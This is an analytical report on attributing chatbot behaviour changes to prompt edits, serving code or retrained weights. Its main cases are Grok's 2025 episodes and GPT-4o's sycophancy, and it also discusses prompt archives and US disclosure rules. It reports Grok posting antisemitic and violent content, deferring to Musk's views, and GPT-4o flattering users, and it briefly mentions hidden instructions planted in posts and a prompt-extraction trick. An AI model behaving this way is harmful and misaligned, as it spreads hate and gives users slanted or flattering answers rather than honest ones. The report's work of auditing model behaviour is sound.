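The irrelevance of the May replies suggests a prompt edit, because the model receives the system prompt in every conversation. A clumsy instruction about South Africa can therefore affect a reply about baseball. But other interventions that apply to every conversation can have the same effect. In 2024, Anthropic made a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude by amplifying the features inside the model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Someone who saw only its answers could easily have attributed them to a prompt.

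The speed of the change is stronger evidence against retraining. Platformer reports that two computer scientists told 404 Media that editing the system prompt is how someone would change a bot's output extremely quickly without caring about the effect on everything else. A prompt edit needed only a few words and a way around the review. Retraining could in principle have produced the same fixation, and xAI could then have restored the old weights, but someone would have had to train and release a visibly broken model.

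xAI's admission adds a good deal, but the company had an interest in how people understood the episode. Blaming one employee's unauthorised edit is more comfortable than admitting a deliberate policy. It was also embarrassing, since xAI had blamed an unapproved edit less than three months earlier. The statement is probably right about the prompt, though it leaves open who wanted the change and why.

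According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, Grok claimed that its instructions were to accept the narrative of white genocide "as real" and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". That wording fits the behaviour very well, but a model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, and Grok could also search X, where users were already guessing at the cause.

Because xAI never published the May text, nobody outside the company can reproduce its effect. A tester could put Grok's alleged wording into a system prompt and ask about baseball. If the model then talked about South Africa, the test would show that such a sentence can cause the behaviour, but not that xAI's prompt contained it. The tester would also struggle to tell how closely the test matched the original episode, because the deletions removed much of the record of how often Grok went off topic.

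The missing text also makes it hard to explain Grok's behaviour on 15 May, when it expressed scepticism about the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, on the grounds that numbers can be manipulated for political narratives. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised edit, but The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether there was a connection. The Decoder suggested that an instruction to doubt mainstream narratives might have carried over from South Africa to the Holocaust. This is plausible, but the South Africa replies had reportedly stopped the day before, so part of the edit would have had to remain in place.

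The ordinary prompt may also have contributed. The first prompts xAI published described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. A tester could check this phrase's effect by asking the same model about the death toll many times, with and without the phrase in its prompt, but could not run the same test on the May edit.

### What a public archive allows

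GitHub stores successive versions of a file and shows which lines changed and when. If Grok's answers shift in the same week as an edit, a tester has a specific line to suspect and can check it by prompt replay or ablation. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) used Grok 4's prompt to check whether a method for detecting changes in answers worked on a real prompt as well as on short invented ones.

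An archive can also provide evidence against a prompt edit. If the answers change while the published prompt stays the same, the cause is more likely to be somewhere else. How much more likely depends on how many edits reach the archive. Suppose that half of all opinion shifts come from prompt edits and half from other causes, that the two never coincide, and that the archive records a fraction *c* of the edits. When answers shift and the archive shows no edit, the probability that an unrecorded edit was responsible is

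P(prompt edit | no recorded edit) = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

If a prompt edit and retraining seemed equally likely at first, and the archive shows no edit, the chance that the prompt was edited anyway is about 9% when the archive captures 90% of edits. The chance rises to 33% when the archive captures only half, which is too high to rule out the prompt. Someone who checks on the day will also miss an edit that the company publishes two weeks late.

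The archive also has to include the prompt for the product that gave the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes separate Grok template files for the X application, grok.com and voice mode. The templates contain conditional blocks, so the final text depends on settings such as whether the system classified the user's question as subjective. Two political questions asked on the same day could therefore come with different instructions, and a tester who doesn't know how the system classified each one may replay the wrong text. The tools available to the model can also affect the answer. The study recommends treating the published prompts as "illustrative defaults" and not as a full specification.

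### How xAI maintained its repository

xAI describes the repository as containing prompts for its Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* also lists prompts for DeepSearch, which summarises research, and for a feature that explains posts.

A public prompt repository is useful only if the company keeps it up to date, and xAI did so inconsistently. Willison recorded that in July 2025 xAI announced changes to Grok 4's prompt and shared the details on GitHub. But that same month, xAI blamed a run of offensive posts partly on a line that never appeared in the repository's history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison called the manual process inadequate and urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates would remove the delay in publishing changes and make it harder to alter the live prompt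 without leaving a public record.

In August 2025, Grok's website accidentally exposed the prompts for several of its personas, including a romantic companion, a doctor and a therapist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes one that told the model to act as a "crazy conspiracist" who spends time on 4chan and watches Infowars videos. A screenshot of a conspiratorial answer from that persona would therefore be poor evidence about Grok's weights or the ordinary assistant's prompt. xAI's description of the repository does not mention the personas, so someone relying on that description might not know about this instruction.

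xAI added templates for Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, a day before the last update that the repository had received by September 2026. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse rated the maintainers' responsiveness "inactive", although its summary of the project still called it actively updated. The repository remains useful for studying Grok's prompts from May to November 2025, with gaps. For a shift in 2026, its lack of edits is almost no evidence that the live prompt stayed the same.

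### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic's prompt archive is longer and more regular than xAI's, and goes back to July 2024, before xAI's repository existed. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that each model now has its own page with dated versions. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt from 15 October 2025 and a revision from 18 January 2026. If that model's answers on the website had shifted in January, the revision would have been an obvious first thing to check.

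Anthropic publishes its prompts as documentation rather than in a repository that tracks each edit. In April 2026, Willison used an AI coding tool to turn the documentation into a version history, with each prompt dated by its publication, and compared the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two Haiku prompts are better for isolating the effect of an edit, because the two Opus models also differ in their weights.

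A prompt edit can also change political answers for reasons that have little to do with ideology. Platformer describes Drew Breunig's review of a 17,000-word Claude prompt that contained many small patches. One patch instructed the model to recognise Trump as president, even though its training data ended in October 2024, before the election. Without that line, the same weights might have produced "Joe Biden" as the answer. A tester who noticed the changed answer could easily mistake the correction for a political adjustment.

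Anthropic's archive, like xAI's, has gaps. It leaves out the versions for other kinds of chat and the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork. In May 2025, the company had also omitted the instructions governing Claude's tools, so *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) relied on leaked text for them. Instructions about tools can affect political answers, as February's search instruction showed.

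When companies don't publish their prompts, researchers often use community collections of leaked ones. *AISPA* (2026) compared copies of the same product's prompt across several collections and found high overlap, but acknowledged that it could not perfectly verify that they matched the deployed versions. The overlap is only modest evidence that the copies are accurate, because the collections may have copied from one another. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) also drew on leaked collections, but used a company's own archive with verified dates to study how prompts grow and change. Attributing a shift in answers requires verified dates, because a genuine prompt with the wrong date can point to the wrong cause.

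*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* warns that a company that does not publish its prompt may still give its model political instructions comparable to Grok's. People could criticise the wording of Grok's prompt partly because xAI had published it.

### US rules on disclosure to government buyers

The US government took up prompt disclosure as part of a dispute about ideological bias. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the models' outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

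The order directs the White House Office of Management and Budget to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation", and to avoid requiring disclosure of specific model weights where practicable. Because the list uses "or", a vendor could disclose evaluations and keep its prompt private.

Russell Vought, the office's director, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It sets two levels of disclosure:

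| Level | What agencies request | System prompt included? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, for every new purchase | Acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, system or data, user resources, and a way to report problems | No |
| Enhanced, if the agency decides it needs more | Details of training, prompts and filters, bias evaluations, customer controls, and changes by resellers | Yes |

An agency can therefore follow the memo without ever asking to see a system prompt. The memo lists prompts under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", although writing one involves no training. This may not matter much to a buyer who receives every document, but an agency trying to explain a shift in a model's answers would need separate, dated records of prompt edits and new weights.

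The memo also advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Agencies can investigate a change without the weights, but they need to know which model version was in service on each date and be able to query the old version after the new one arrives. The memo guarantees neither, although its optional list includes tools for comparing outputs across models.

The memo's rules on later changes are also loose. In a footnote, Vought recommends that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI enhancements, features or components. A new model would probably count, but a one-line prompt edit might not. The memo doesn't require a continuous history of the prompt, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it.

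The disclosures go to the agency, with no requirement to publish them. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises this secrecy, the memo's reliance on vendors to evaluate themselves, and its weak treatment of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable". In September 2025, before the memo appeared, xAI signed an 18-month contract to supply Grok. Hickok also found that the main government website did not list which models or versions xAI and OpenAI provided. Without a version name, an outsider can't choose the right snapshot to test or match it to a prompt.

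In June 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, sought comments on a draft contract clause. An earlier draft had required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems followed the order's principles. According to Jenner & Block, the June version dropped the reference to commercial efforts and required contractors to ensure compliance. However, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version also exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation. Companies that regard their system prompts as confidential might try to use that exemption to withhold them.

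## July 2025: the "politically incorrect" instruction and the antisemitic posts

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference, but he did not say what had changed. Over the same weekend, xAI edited Grok's published prompt, adding instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as they were well substantiated. JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* dates the second instruction to Sunday 6 July, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, dates the edit to Monday. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, who thought the edit explained why Grok's answers had moved to the right.

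The move to the right may have started before the edit appeared in public. When a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok answered that it would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. *No, Grok, No* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces the thread, in which another user said the published prompts hadn't changed and suspected the sources Grok was retrieving. xAI may have been running the new prompt before publishing it, the 4 July update may have included new weights, or the search may have returned a partisan source, and one thread isn't enough to tell which.

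Mowshowitz also describes an exchange about Hollywood that seems to come from the same few days. In response to leading questions, Grok said that Jewish executives dominate the major studios and that critics linked this to progressive content. xAI later blamed a change that went live late on 7 July, so its explanation doesn't cover this exchange if it happened earlier.

### The posts of 8 July

Grok's answers became far worse on Tuesday 8 July. After a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp "future fascists", Grok responded with an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". Another user asked why Hitler would be effective, and Grok described round-ups and camps, Czopek recounts. It also called itself "MechaHitler",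 a name from a 1992 video game, and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him, according to Jewish Insider.

xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. It also deleted the "politically incorrect" line that day, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok's behaviour "appeared to stem" from the weekend's instructions. This was a natural conclusion, since the line was new, its wording fitted the posts, and xAI had just removed it. But outsiders could see only some of the changes that xAI made that week:

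| Date in July | Change | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unspecified "improvement" to Grok | Musk's announcement |
| 6 or 7 | Lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims | The published prompt |
| 7, about 11 p.m. | Old instructions added to the bot on X | Nothing until xAI's statement of 12 July |
| 8 | "Politically incorrect" line deleted | The published prompt |
| 8, about 3:13 p.m. | Bot disabled | Its text replies stopped |
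| 8, evening | Action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts" | A post without technical details |
| 9 | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 | xAI's launch |
| About 12 | "Politically incorrect" line restored in revised form | The published prompt |
| 15 | Lines on Grok's identity and opinions | The published prompt |

The bot's recovery is poor evidence of what caused the offensive posts. Before the bot returned, xAI removed instructions, apparently added a filter and rewrote some of the bot's code. If the switch to Grok 4 included the bot on X, the weights changed too. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of hateful replies.

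xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line within a week, so it evidently did not regard the line as the main cause of the antisemitic posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims if they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The revision also told Grok to assume that both X users and the media are biased. In mid-July the instruction was in Grok 4's prompt too, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes it without the words about empirical evidence.

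By 15 July the episode was affecting Grok's answers. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it didn't have one, and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison recorded that xAI responded with an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. The "MechaHitler" answers that week came from search results about the original posts, but a user who got one could easily have concluded that xAI had failed to remove the faulty instructions.

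### xAI's explanation

xAI published its account late on Friday 11 July in California, which was already 12 July in much of the world. It apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior", in the words quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and blamed an update to a "code path upstream of the @grok bot". This means software that prepares the model's input before the model runs. The statement, which the website *groks instructies* reposted, described the update as independent of the language model.

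According to xAI, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally added instructions the company had stopped using. These instructions affected how the bot interpreted users' posts. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

The statement lists eleven appended instructions. Several were harmless, such as replying in the same language as the post. To find the cause, xAI conducted "multiple ablations and experiments", and it identified three instructions as responsible:

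- Grok tells it like it is and doesn't mind offending "politically correct" people.
- Grok should pick up a post's tone, context and language and match them in its reply.
- Grok should answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already contains.

xAI didn't match each instruction to its own effect, except for the one about tone. It reported that this instruction made Grok give priority to earlier posts in the thread, even hateful ones, over responding responsibly or refusing. The request to be engaging seems to account for another effect in the statement, which was that Grok set aside its "core values" and expressed unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user. The first instruction presumably removed a reason for holding back. xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, later grouped it with the tone instruction in a letter to lawmakers, writing that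 such directives caused the bot to "prioritize engagement over responsible behavior".

The tone instruction could have made a thread more hostile with each reply. Grok receives earlier posts as input, so a hostile post could lead it to reply in the same tone. If that reply then became part of the thread, the next reply would have two hostile posts to match. The exchange about Steinberg fits this pattern, because the troll's post came first and Grok's answers became more extreme as users asked follow-up questions.

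Other posts fit less well. Engadget reported that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting. Screenshots can't show how often this happened, because they may leave out earlier posts and, as Mowshowitz pointed out, messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions. Checking this would require the complete input for each reply, which only xAI had.

### How to ablate a prompt

To ablate the July prompt, a tester would first collect threads that had produced hateful replies, plus ordinary threads for comparison. The tester would save the exact text of each thread and any search results, and keep the weights and sampling settings fixed.

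Next, the tester generates many replies to each thread with all the appended instructions in place. Reviewers who don't know which prompt produced a reply mark whether it is hateful, which gives a baseline rate. The tester then removes one instruction, generates the same number of replies to the same threads, and compares the rates. After doing this for every instruction, the tester should also add each one alone to the clean prompt.

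Both directions are necessary because instructions can duplicate or depend on one another. Here are two invented cases, with the share of replies that reviewers mark as hateful:

| Instructions present | Either one is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Tone only | 19% | 2% |
| Engagement only | 19% | 2% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

In the first case, removing either instruction from the full prompt lowers the rate by only one point, so a tester who removed instructions one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In the second case, removing either one lowers the rate by 18 points, so each seems responsible for the entire problem, but adding either one alone to the clean prompt would not raise the rate.

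Testing every combination of three instructions takes 2³ = 8 versions of the prompt. Generating 40 replies to each of 50 threads with every version produces 16,000 replies, which is manageable for a company that owns the model. All eleven appended instructions would need 2¹¹ = 2,048 versions, so a tester would normally remove them one at a time first, then remove groups of related ones, and test every combination only for the few that seem to matter. This shortcut can miss instructions that duplicate each other.

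xAI didn't publish the rate of hateful replies for each version of the prompt, the number of replies behind each rate, the rules for marking a reply as hateful, or the exact model. It also didn't disclose whether any one of the three instructions was enough to produce hateful replies, or whether it tested them in combination. The wording of the first instruction is slightly uncertain, because xAI's statement gives it as both "You tell like it is" and "You tell it like it is".

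xAI also reported that it had simulated the original posts and threads to confirm the fix. This is a sensible check, but it can look more successful than it is. The threads in such a test are there because Grok happened to produce a terrible reply. If a thread had a 10% chance of getting one from the faulty prompt, a single rerun with that same faulty prompt would look fine nine times out of ten. The simulations are therefore informative only if xAI also reran the threads with the old instructions and got many more hateful replies.

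The tests also need to be numerous. If *n* independent tests produce no hateful replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean replies, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 hateful replies a day from a bot that answered 100,000 similar posts daily.

### The instruction missing from the public history

Simon Willison, who posted the ablation passage on 12 July, checked xAI's account against the company's repository. He reported that the instruction about not being afraid to offend people did not appear in the history of the published prompts. So the repository was missing part of the text that xAI said had caused the worst replies.

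This gap doesn't show that xAI invented the instruction. The repository began in May 2025, so it wouldn't include a prompt that xAI had retired earlier. Some of the appended text looks like an older Grok prompt. It includes "You are extremely skeptical" and a warning not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and both ideas appeared in the prompt xAI published in May. The bot may also have taken the text from another part of the code that xAI never published.

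The missing text undermined outsiders' arguments at the time. Many blamed the visible "politically incorrect" line. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, thought that line was too weak to explain the posts and considered a change in training more likely. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that relying on one such prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric was like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Mowshowitz also doubted that the visible line could have caused the posts and treated fine-tuning as the baseline explanation.

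Messing and Mowshowitz may well have been right about the visible line, but inferring retraining from it required having seen all the relevant instructions. If a second, hidden change to the prompt was possible, the weakness of the visible one is much weaker evidence for retraining. Mowshowitz's article quoted Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, on a larger prompt edit two days earlier that had removed warnings about trusting X posts and search results. Even this more careful reading of the public text would have missed the appended instructions.

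The visible line could still have contributed. It was probably in force for at least part of the 16 hours, along with a hidden instruction that meant something similar. xAI didn't mention the line in its statement, so outsiders can't tell whether the ablations included it. The omission matters because knowing whether the three instructions had the same effect without the weekend's edit would help explain the posts. The New York Times later found that the published July prompts moved Grok's political answers to the right, but a rightward shift on ordinary questions is very different from praise for Hitler.

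### Whether the model was at fault

xAI maintained that the model was not responsible. In the August letter that Jewish Insider obtained, Lim called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that it involved no change to the model's parameters (its weights), training data or fine-tuning. The problem was confined to the bot's "integration layer on X", which is a serving layer.

Some independent evidence supports this. Mowshowitz noted reports that Grok's private tab had not behaved like the public bot. If both used the same weights, the weights alone could not have caused the posts. The comparison is informal, though, and users of the private tab were not usually asking Grok to join a hostile thread. The timing also fits a change to the bot's instructions better than a new round of training, which would have had to coincide with that night's code update.

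But xAI's claim conflates what changed on 7 July with why Grok responded as it did. Old instructions could have triggered the posts without any change to the weights, but the weights would still have determined how the model responded to those instructions. Another model might respond to an instruction to "reflect the tone" by becoming more casual while refusing to repeat the hatred.

Representatives Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon, Josh Gottheimer and other House members raised this objection on 10 July, before xAI had explained the posts. They asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected "biases or patterns embedded in its training data and model weights". Mowshowitz was very confident that adding the visible "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. His claim is a prediction, and that line was not one of the three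 instructions xAI blamed.

A researcher could easily test a better version by giving the eleven appended instructions and the same hostile threads to Grok 3 and several other models. If Grok praised Hitler in many of its replies and the others almost never did, the instructions would explain why Grok changed that day, and the weights would explain why it was so vulnerable. If all the models did so, Grok's training would look much less unusual.

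On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". This suggests that the model itself was partly responsible, because although a system prompt can encourage such behaviour, how readily a model gives in to users depends heavily on training. There were also signs that xAI had been using training to change Grok's politics. A Business Insider investigation, cited by CBS News, found that xAI had instructed its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology". In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and many of the replies were false.

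None of this shows that xAI trained Grok on those replies before 8 July. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* says that a badly worded prompt and new training data probably both contributed. Even a small amount of training could have mattered. Mowshowitz raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ones.

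The largest gap in xAI's account is the update of 4 July. Lim denied that changes to the weights were involved in "this incident", which xAI dated from the night of 7 July. If xAI had deployed new weights on 4 July, that denial could be narrowly true even though the old instructions would have done much less harm with the previous weights. Read reports that Walls suspected xAI might have been running Grok 4 on X before its launch. Walls's evidence was that the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's posts when asked for its opinions. This is suggestive at best, since an instruction or a confusing thread could also make a model answer in someone else's voice.

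xAI's testing records could settle some of this. The company said it evaluated each new model, first alone and then connected to the bot, but a change to upstream code might not have triggered the same tests. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), lawmakers asked whether xAI had followed a different process for the 4 July release and whether its tests had shown any warning signs. According to her office, Senator Jacky Rosen later complained that xAI had not answered any of the questions in a bipartisan letter about the posts, apparently this one.

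## July 2025 onward: Grok 4 looks up Musk's views without being told to

Within two days of Grok 4's launch on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts on X before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. The antisemitic posts of 8 July had followed a change to the bot's instructions, but the prompt that users got Grok 4 to recite contained no instruction to consult Musk.

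The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4, "Who do you support in the Israel vs. Palestine conflict? One word answer only". Of the 64 citations Grok gave, 54 referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). That count comes from one answer and doesn't measure how often Grok looked up Musk's views. A single search limited to Musk's account could produce dozens of such citations.

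Willison (*Grok*, 2025) got the same behaviour on the first attempt, using a paid subscription. In its visible reasoning, Grok wrote that it had no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

TechCrunch found similar searches when it asked Grok about immigration, and Grok's logs also showed them for abortion and the First Amendment, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Grok did not refer to Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

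Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that the news agency AFP found Grok cited Musk for certain questions but not in most cases. Willison knew of four runs of the Israel question. Grok searched for Musk's views in three of them, and in the fourth it searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Those four runs weren't a random sample, because people are more likely to post a strange result than an ordinary one. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 19% to 99%.

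When AFP asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok looked at polls, then checked Musk's posts and found that the recent ones didn't mention the race. It then wrote that the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani's proposal for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". So Grok was also inferring Musk's likely view when it couldn't find a statement from him.

### Was there a hidden instruction?

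The simplest explanation would be an instruction to check Musk's opinions, and Gizmodo suggested that xAI's developers were manipulating Grok's answers this way. Willison doubted it. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which allowed it to share the prompt if a user explicitly asked. The prompt told Grok to find sources representing all sides when a controversial question needed a search. Willison also asked for the search tool's instructions, and neither text Grok gave him mentioned Musk.

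Willison's best guess was that Grok "knew" it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and that Musk owned xAI, so its reasoning often led to a search for Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes a comment from Grok that makes the same connection: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

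The searches are stronger evidence than that comment because they record something the model did, while a model's written reasons may not match what determined its answer.

Grok's response to a reworded question also supports Willison's guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran three web searches and two X searches. Instead of the one-word answer he requested, it gave a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. This would be expected if Grok looked for Musk's views as a substitute for its own, since the reworded question didn't ask for Grok's opinion. However, Willison reports only one run of the reworded question.

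On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but, knowing that it was Grok 4 by xAI, searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

The behaviour therefore seems to have had several causes. The prompt stated that xAI had built the model, and also mentioned searching on controversial subjects. The step from "built by xAI" to "find out what Musk thinks" most likely came from the weights, which linked xAI to Musk, and the search tool let the model look up his views. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI had trained Grok 4, unlike Grok 3, to use certain tools, which probably also made such searches more likely.

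A hidden instruction remained possible. xAI's published prompts had already omitted text that the company blamed for the 8 July posts, and a prompt reproduced in Grok's output could also be incomplete. xAI's software might also have added a line about Musk only when a user asked for Grok's opinion, which would explain why questions worded with "you" and "one" produced different searches. Grok's response to AFP that it had no instructions to consult Musk is weak evidence, because a model's account of its own instructions is unreliable.

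Willison later added that a display fault might explain Grok 4 Heavy's refusal to show its prompt, which some people saw as a sign of secrecy. The prompt apparently contained formatting tags that the interface failed to show correctly, and a user recovered some of the text by asking the model to write the tags differently.

The best evidence against a hidden instruction is xAI's admission that the model itself needed fixing. If a line in the prompt had been responsible, xAI could have deleted it and blamed its author, as it did in February. Admitting a flaw in a newly launched model was probably more embarrassing. In one run, Grok also looked up its own past statements instead of Musk's, which would be unlikely if the prompt always told it to consult him.

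Several tests could have separated these explanations more cleanly:

| Test | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Replace "built by xAI" in the prompt with another company's name | Whether that line leads the model to Musk |
| Use the API with no system prompt and a search tool that the tester controls | Whether the searches depend on instructions in the app |
| Turn search off and repeat the political questions | Whether the answers match Musk's views even without his posts |
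| Ask the "you" and "one" versions hundreds of times each | How much the request for Grok's own opinion matters |

The API test is weak because xAI may add its own text to API queries. If the searches for Musk continued without a system prompt, that added text could still be responsible. If they stopped, the cause might be the app's instructions or just the absence of the line telling the model who built it.

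Even if the behavior came from the weights, xAI may or may not have intended it. Willison thought there was a good chance that it was unintended. But during training, xAI could also have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, which might also have taught the model to look up his opinions. At the time, xAI hadn't published a system card describing the model's training and testing, so outsiders had little evidence of whether the behavior was intended.

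### xAI edits the prompt and promises a new model

By 13 July xAI had added a note to Grok's system prompt. According to The Decoder, xAI used it to instruct Grok not to automatically derive its preferences on subjective questions from its developers' public statements, particularly Musk's. xAI acknowledged in the note that doing so was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

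Two days later xAI announced further edits, which Willison (2025) traced in the public repository. One required Grok's answers to come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The other was the instruction xAI wrote after Grok searched for its own surname and found "MechaHitler". That instruction also covered questions about Grok's "preferences", and told the model to trust its own values and avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

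These instructions could stop the searches without changing what the model had learned about Musk. Grok's weights would still link it to xAI and xAI to Musk, and they presumably contain a lot of information about his opinions. The mayoral example suggests that Grok could estimate Musk's view of a subject without finding a post about it. It might therefore stop searching, as instructed, but still give answers that Musk would like.

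That would be harder to detect, because users had first noticed the behaviour through the searches. A tester would need to compare answers from before and after the edit, preferably on subjects where Musk holds unusual views. xAI doesn't appear to have published such a comparison, or to have said whether it released the promised fix to the model.

A behaviour that stops after a prompt edit may therefore have started somewhere else. Suppose that the prompt and the weights initially seem equally likely to have caused a behaviour. Suppose also that a well-written edit would stop it 95% of the time if it came from the prompt, and 75% of the time if it came from the weights. If the edit works, the probability that the prompt was the cause is

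0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75) = 56%

The successful edit has raised the probability by only six points. (These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever prompt edits are good at suppressing trained behaviour.)

Deleting an instruction gives better evidence about the cause of a behaviour than adding one. If a behaviour stops when a line is deleted and everything else stays the same, the line was at least part of the cause. xAI made this kind of edit in February 2025, when it deleted the instruction to ignore sources that said Musk and Trump spread misinformation. To stop Grok 4 looking up Musk's views, xAI added new instructions, and an added instruction can suppress a behaviour whatever caused it.

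### Restoring the earlier GPT-4o

OpenAI's response to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 shows that a successful prompt edit can suggest the wrong cause. The company replaced the line "Try to match the user's vibe" with an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the old line wasn't the cause. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

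Putting OpenAI's dates next to the prompts gives a rough comparison of the weights and the instructions:

| Period in 2025 | Weights | Instructions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier GPT-4o | Apparently the "vibe" line | More balanced |
| 25 to 27 April | Updated GPT-4o | The "vibe" line | Much more flattering |
| From late on 27 April | Updated GPT-4o, which OpenAI began replacing on 28 April | "Avoid flattery" | Less flattering, to an unknown degree |
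| After the rollback | Earlier GPT-4o | Unclear | More balanced |

The first two rows are the most useful. If the "vibe" line was already there before 24 April, flattery increased when the weights changed while the line stayed the same. The line may have contributed to the flattery, but it can't by itself explain why the behaviour changed that week.

The training changes that OpenAI blamed had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery under control. The company had also seen user memory make flattery worse in some cases, so a serving layer may have contributed. OpenAI didn't publish flattery scores for each stage. It described the prompt edit as a way "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", which suggests some of the problem remained.

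xAI couldn't easily have copied OpenAI's rollback in July. Grok 4 had only just launched, so the company would probably have had to return to Grok 3 or train Grok 4 further. Restoring old weights doesn't repair the training process that produced the bad update, either. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company therefore planned to refine both its core training techniques and its system prompts.

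### Musk's plan to change the training data

Musk had already proposed changing Grok by retraining it. In June 2025, he wrote that foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like Grok) contain "far too much garbage" when trained on uncorrected data. The Decoder reports that he planned to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to retrain the model on the result. He had also complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media".

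The plan makes sense only if Musk believed that new instructions would not be enough, though he offered no test comparing the effects of prompts and training data, and he was also promoting a future version of Grok. A prompt can tell a model to distrust the media, but the model still depends on its training to tell what is true, unless a search supplies something better.

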